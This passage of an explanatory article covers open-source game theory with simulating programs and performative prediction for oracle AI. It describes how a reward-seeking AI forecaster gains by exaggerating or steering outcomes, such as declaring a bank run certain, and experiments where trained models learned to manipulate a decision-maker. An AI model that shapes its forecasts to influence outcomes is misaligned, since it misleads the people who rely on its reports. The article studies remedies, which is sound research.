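Grounded bots cannot sustain this outcome. If player 2's program is greedy with probability q in every round, player 1's bot detects this with probability at most q. Player 2 then averages at least (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which is $2.25 when q is 1/4. For small q, player 2 gains 4q from greed and loses only 2q when player 1 keeps the money.

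Simulationist programs can easily sustain the outcome in which player 1 sends the money and player 2 is fair. Player 2 submits a program that is always fair. Player 1 submits one that runs player 2's program twice, first with the odd-numbered entries of its list and then with the even-numbered ones, and sends the money only if player 2's program is fair both times. If player 2 switches to a program that is greedy with probability q, player 1 sends with probability (1 − q)², so player 2 averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q). For every q above zero, this is less than the $2 player 2 earns by always being fair. At q = 1/4, for example, it is about $1.69.

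The double check is possible because player 2's program does not simulate anything. If both programs took several fresh samples of each other, they might never halt. In the interview, Oesterheld said that when only one player needs to simulate, that player's program could run 10,000 simulations.

### Why the pirates still cannot cooperate

Even so, no simulationist programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates with only private random numbers. The proof assumes that the programs still halt if one player switches to any program that halts whenever the original would. This assumption excludes programs that enforce good behaviour through the threat of running forever.

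The main idea is that every simulationist program has something like a time step. For a given list of random numbers, the time step is one more than the length of the program's longest chain of nested simulations. A program that runs no simulations is on time step 1, and one whose simulations run no further simulations is on time step 2.

A player can deviate by submitting a program that works out its own time step, follows the original program on early steps, and behaves differently from some step onwards. If pirate 1 starts defecting at step 5, another program can detect this only from step 6, because each program simulates the others only on earlier steps. An equilibrium must therefore make every deviation of this kind unprofitable. Cooper and colleagues show that this condition is necessary even if the players learn each other's exact probabilities at all earlier steps, so taking more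 samples cannot remove it. The players can also have completely different chances of being on each step.

For any choice of probabilities in the pirate example, there is a latest step that pirate 1 reaches or passes at least 3/4 of the time. Suppose pirate 1 defects from that step onwards.

- Punishing by defecting fails, because pirate 1 gets 14 at least 3/4 of the time, or at least 10 1/2 on average. The others must therefore hire lawyers.
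- Even if pirate 3 always hires one, pirate 2 must do so at least 3/4 of the time. If pirate 1 defects exactly 3/4 of the time, each failure by pirate 2 gives pirate 1 an average gain of 3, while each success costs pirate 1 only 1. More frequent defection requires pirate 2 to succeed even more often.
- Pirate 2 must therefore be at least one step later than pirate 1's chosen step at least 3/4 of the time.
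- But pirate 2 could defect from that later step, and by the same argument pirate 1 would have to be at least one step later still, again at least 3/4 of the time.

This is a contradiction, because pirate 1's step was chosen to be the latest one that pirate 1 reaches that often. To deter each other, the two pirates would need ever longer chains of simulations, which programs that halt cannot produce.

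Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs avoid this problem. If every program hires a lawyer when the texts differ, then whenever one pirate changes their program's text, both of the others notice, without using random numbers. The copy check can therefore support an outcome that simulation cannot when random numbers are private, though it still fails if the texts differ by only an extra space.

### What remains uncharacterised

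Nobody has found exactly which equilibria simulationist programs can reach with private random numbers. The time-step test rules some out, but an equilibrium that passes may still have no programs that reach it.

For two players, Cooper and colleagues prove that a large class of outcomes passes. Each player must get more than the minimax payoff, and switching to any other pair of strategies must leave someone worse off. Someone must also be worse off when the effects of each player switching alone are added together, because this sum is what matters when both changes are small. Mutual giving in the prisoner's dilemma and the fair outcome in the second trust game both meet these conditions. It is not yet known whether simulationist programs can always reach such outcomes.

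The paper sketches a candidate program that takes several samples of each opponent at early time steps and one at later steps. To avoid punishing players for carrying out punishments, the program checks whether each move is what the agreed program would have chosen given the same simulations. Cooper and colleagues conjecture, without proof, which equilibria the candidate program can reach. They do not know how far these fall short of what the test allows.

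The candidate also lets players have different patterns of time steps, which some games require. In one example, a government can become a dictatorship and 99 citizens can evade taxes. Deterring evasion requires the government to be more likely than any citizen to reach very late steps, but some citizen must be more likely than the government to reach certain earlier steps to deter dictatorship. Grounded bots cannot meet both requirements, even if each has its own ε, but other patterns pass the test.

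### Later work

Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study a player who can pay to simulate an opponent and learn their exact probabilities. Simulation does not help in a basic trust game, because the opponent would cooperate only just often enough to earn trust, leaving the player too little profit to cover the fee. It can help if the player can also choose partial trust.

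Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had a language model write and revise programs that could read each other's code. Agents instructed to deceive did not substantially outperform their opponents. In a separate test, models were worse at predicting programs that use randomness. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* reports prisoner's dilemma experiments in which greater transparency sustained more cooperation.

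## Honest forecasts when the forecast affects the outcome

Cooper's other main result concerns a single forecaster. In an example Oesterheld and colleagues use, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of a run can therefore help cause one. Machine learning researchers call prediction that influences the outcome it predicts "performative prediction".

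The problem matters for oracle AI, a proposal to build a system that only makes predictions and does not pursue goals of its own. Such a system might be safer than one that acts. But if it earns a reward for its forecasts, and they change what happens, it has an incentive to choose forecasts for their effects.

### Rewarding honesty in the ordinary case

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the forecast and what then happens. The quadratic score, for example, is twice the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities in the forecast. Someone who reports a 70% chance of rain gets 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it doesn't.

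If the forecaster believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% earns 0.58 on average. Any other report earns less; reporting 80%, for example, earns 0.56. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true probabilities is always the only best choice. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Developers train language models on an equivalent measure.

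The guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the weather. To drop this assumption, Oesterheld and colleagues introduce a function f, which maps each possible report p to the belief f(p) the forecaster would hold after making that report. The forecaster knows f, but the person asking for the forecast does not. A report is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it matches the forecaster's belief after accounting for the report's own influence. An optimal report has the highest expected score, also accounting for that influence.

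In the bank example, f has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. A report of 30% is too high because it makes the chance of a run about 25%, and a report of 80% is too low because it makes the chance about 82%. If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. It has exactly one if any change in the report changes the belief by at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change.

Oesterheld and colleagues take fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can rely on them. If the report may differ from the resulting probability by any amount, the reader learns nothing from it. But the standard doesn't determine which fixed point to choose. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally honest, though the bank's depositors would much prefer 10%. They note that, ideally, a very capable oracle would not think about how to influence the world at all.

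### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose an event has two possible outcomes, and reporting a probability p for the first makes its real chance f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7). Raising the report by ten percentage points raises the real chance by two points. The only honest report is 70%, because no other report equals the chance it produces.

The expected quadratic score is a measure of how predictable the outcome is, minus a penalty for inaccuracy. The measure of predictability is the sum of the squares of the true probabilities, which is larger when one outcome is much more likely than the other. The penalty is the squared distance between the report and the true probabilities.

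| Report | Resulting belief | Predictability | Penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 0.565 | 0.013 | 0.552 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.580 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.591 | 0.006 | 0.585 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.597 | 0.013 | 0.584 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.615 | 0.051 | 0.564 |

The best report is about 76.7%, even though the forecaster believes that making this report results in a chance of only 71.3%. Exaggerating makes the outcome easier to predict, and up to a point this benefit outweighs the loss of accuracy. If a higher report lowered the chance instead, the forecaster would do best to understate the chance, for the same reason.

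*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the 2022 blog post that grew into the paper, compares the forecaster to a trader who holds many contracts that pay out if a certain candidate wins. If buying more contracts at too high a price improves the candidate's chances, the trader may accept a loss on the new contracts to raise the value of the ones they already hold.

The distortion can be much worse when the forecast has a stronger influence on the outcome. In the bank example, the honest reports of 10% and 90% each score 0.82 under the quadratic score. But the highest-scoring report is 100%, which makes a run 94.6% likely and scores 0.892. A forecaster maximising this score would therefore report that a run was certain, although it could honestly have reported 10%.

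### How common and how large the errors are

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and varied distribution, and the scoring rule is strictly proper and smooth, then with probability 1 no fixed point is an optimal report. The result does not cover forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero.

The reason is that a small exaggeration incurs only a very small penalty, since the penalty depends on the square of the error. In the example above, moving the report from 70% to 71% adds about 0.0016 to the predictability part of the score and only about 0.0001 to the penalty. An honest report can be optimal only if the gain in predictability disappears, as it does at exactly 50% under the quadratic score, or if a small change to the report has no effect on the outcome.

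The paper also bounds the error of an optimal report. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p. The error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence times the slope of G at the report, divided by the curvature of G there. For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the bound simplifies to the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the example, the bound is 0.2 × 26.7, or 5.3 percentage points, which equals the gap between 76.7% and 71.3%.

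The size of the error therefore depends on the scoring rule. With an influence of 0.2, the error can reach ten points under the quadratic score, but only about four and a half under the logarithmic score. In the same example, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 75.2%.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five outcomes, using the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random linear functions f and computed the optimal report for each, abandoning 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the mean Euclidean distance between the reported and resulting probabilities was 0.100, and the median was 0.076. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven gives a distance of about 0.100.

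The simulation is a toy setting. Its random functions make some forecasts very influential, and nobody has measured how strongly real forecasts of this kind affect their outcomes. Still, the simulation suggests that large errors don't require a carefully chosen example.

### Looking for a better scoring rule

The error depends on the slope of G relative to its curvature, and with two outcomes, an exponential function can keep this ratio small everywhere. If G(p) is proportional to e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K, and the error is at most the influence divided by K. So if the influence has a known limit, a large enough K gives a strictly proper rule with an error as small as one likes. With K = 20, the best report in the example falls to 71.25%, and the resulting belief is 70.25%.

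However, this makes the stakes extremely uneven. With K = 20, the same small misreport lowers the expected reward about 22,000 times as much when the true chance is 75% as when it is 25%. Halving the permitted error requires doubling K, which raises the ratio to nearly 500 million. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well only in the range where the rewards are large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

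The exponential rule also leaves the forecaster with a preference between fixed points. If p is the chance of a bank run, an honest forecast of 90% scores far higher than an honest forecast of 10%, so the forecaster would still do best by bringing about a run. Defining p as the chance that no run happens would reverse this preference, but whoever writes the rule must then know which outcome is better, and the forecaster still has an incentive to influence what happens.

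With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The possible forecasts form a triangle, rather than the line segment they form with two outcomes, so G has contour lines along which honest forecasts all get the same expected score. The proof constructs an f for which moving the report along such a line pushes the true probabilities towards a region where scores are higher. Making G steeper or more curved doesn't stop the forecaster from gaining this way.

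However, when the influence is weak, the proof guarantees an error of only about 0.013 times the influence, again in Euclidean distance. The theorem therefore rules out near-perfect accuracy, but other rules could still do much better than the quadratic score.

### Holding the outcome fixed

Another approach keeps the scoring rule and changes what the forecaster optimises. The forecaster holds its current belief about the outcome fixed, finds the report with the best expected score under that belief, and only then updates the belief to reflect the new report. Under a strictly proper rule, the best report equals the current belief, so the process can stop only at a fixed point. A report that is best given the probabilities it produces is called performatively stable, and under strictly proper rules the performatively stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

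In the example with one fixed point, a forecaster who starts at 90% moves to 74%, then 70.8%, and soon arrives at 70%. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe how ordinary training can move forecasts toward a fixed point in this way. A model makes a forecast, the outcome occurs, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to score better on that outcome, without calculating how a different forecast would have changed it. Programmers call the device that blocks this calculation a stop-gradient.

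The method doesn't control which fixed point the forecaster reaches. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, while one who starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Treutlein and Hudson think it is safer for the starting point to determine the fixed point than for the AI to choose one in pursuit of a goal, but they note that the search for a fixed point can also affect the world. They think an oracle is safest if it forecasts only things it cannot influence.

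The incentive to exaggerate can also return in other ways. Reinforcement learning that rewards the total score again rewards the model for influencing the outcome through its forecast. So does trying several training methods and keeping the one whose models score best. Even if training never rewards influence, the model may behave differently once its forecasts have real effects.

A prediction market with many small traders comes close to the same result, because no trader can move the outcome much. Suppose ten equal traders each submit a forecast, the average forecast determines the outcome's probability as in the example, and each trader earns the quadratic score. In equilibrium they all report about 70.5%, and the true chance is about 70.1%. A trader with a large share of the market would again have a reason to exaggerate.

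### Competition between forecasters

When a forecast affects the outcome only because somebody acts on it, as is often the case, one can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. This removes the original problem but creates another, which Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described in 2010. Suppose a doctor wants to choose the treatment more likely to work, and treatment A works 50% of the time while treatment B works 25% of the time. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the doctor chooses A, and the forecaster scores −0.69 on average under the logarithmic score. If the forecaster instead says that A works only 20% of the time, the doctor chooses B. The outcome is then easier to predict, so the forecaster scores −0.56 on average, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was wrong because A isn't tried.

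*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024, published at AAAI in 2025) proposes using two or more forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises everyone's score. Suppose the doctor believes the more favourable of two forecasts for each treatment. If both forecasters say 20% for treatment A, either can switch to the honest forecast of 50%. The doctor then chooses A, and the honest forecaster outscores the other by 0.22 on average. If one forecaster instead gives an inflated forecast for treatment B, the other can report honestly about B and score higher.

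Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the doctor chooses the better treatment and all forecasts for it are honest. Forecasts for the other treatment may be somewhat wrong, since nobody checks them. Hudson also shows that any rule with these properties must be zero-sum if it treats all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike.

These results change the original problem by requiring several forecasters and by requiring that forecasts affect the outcome only through a choice among listed actions. Hudson points out that if a diner lists only restaurants, a forecast could still influence what the diner orders. The diner may therefore need a very long list, though the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The main theorems also assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

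Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker usually chose the actions the forecasts favoured. Hudson trained the forecasting models using gradients that included their influence on the decision, so they could learn to manipulate it. Without the zero-sum rule, the models became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With the rule, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker did better.

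In a second experiment, zero-sum training also removed manipulation that models had already learned. Training a model against an identical copy of itself worked about as well as blocking the gradient through the decision, because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. A version with two differing forecasts from the same model worked faster and better. Hudson suspects this is because it led to a wider range of actions.

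### Removing the reward for predictability

The 2023 paper mostly considers continuous influence, which guarantees that an honest forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) allows cases where none exists. Suppose that officials impose social distancing only if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above 50%, and that distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 50% then makes the chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100%, so no forecast can be right. But a forecaster can still correctly predict many cases if there is no distancing and few if there is.

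This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the thing it is conditional on, and nothing else influences both. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules can still reward dishonesty in this setting, as in the doctor's case, and offer two remedies for a single forecaster.

One method is to pay the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. If treatment A is 25 percentage points more likely to work than treatment B, a bonus worth less than that difference cannot make it profitable to steer the doctor towards B. Unlike Hudson's method, this one requires the doctor to put a value on every outcome and to know a minimum difference in expected value between any two actions.

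The other remedy is to remove the predictability part of the score and reward only accuracy. A reader of the 2022 post had asked whether a rule could stop rewarding extreme probabilities in this way, and guessed that it might require scoring forecasts in batches. Boeken and colleagues' version does need several outcomes under the same forecast. It uses them to estimate the true probabilities, measures the squared distance between that estimate and the forecast, and subtracts the part of the distance due to chance. On average, the result is the true squared error, which is zero only for an honest forecast.

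This remedy works even when the forecast affects the outcome other than through a listed action, provided an honest forecast exists. It avoids the 2023 paper's negative results because the payment depends on more than one outcome. It also removes the preference for extreme fixed points. In the bank example, honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all earn the same. But the method needs at least two outcomes for each condition the forecast covers, and a newspaper that publishes one forecast about one bank will observe only one outcome.
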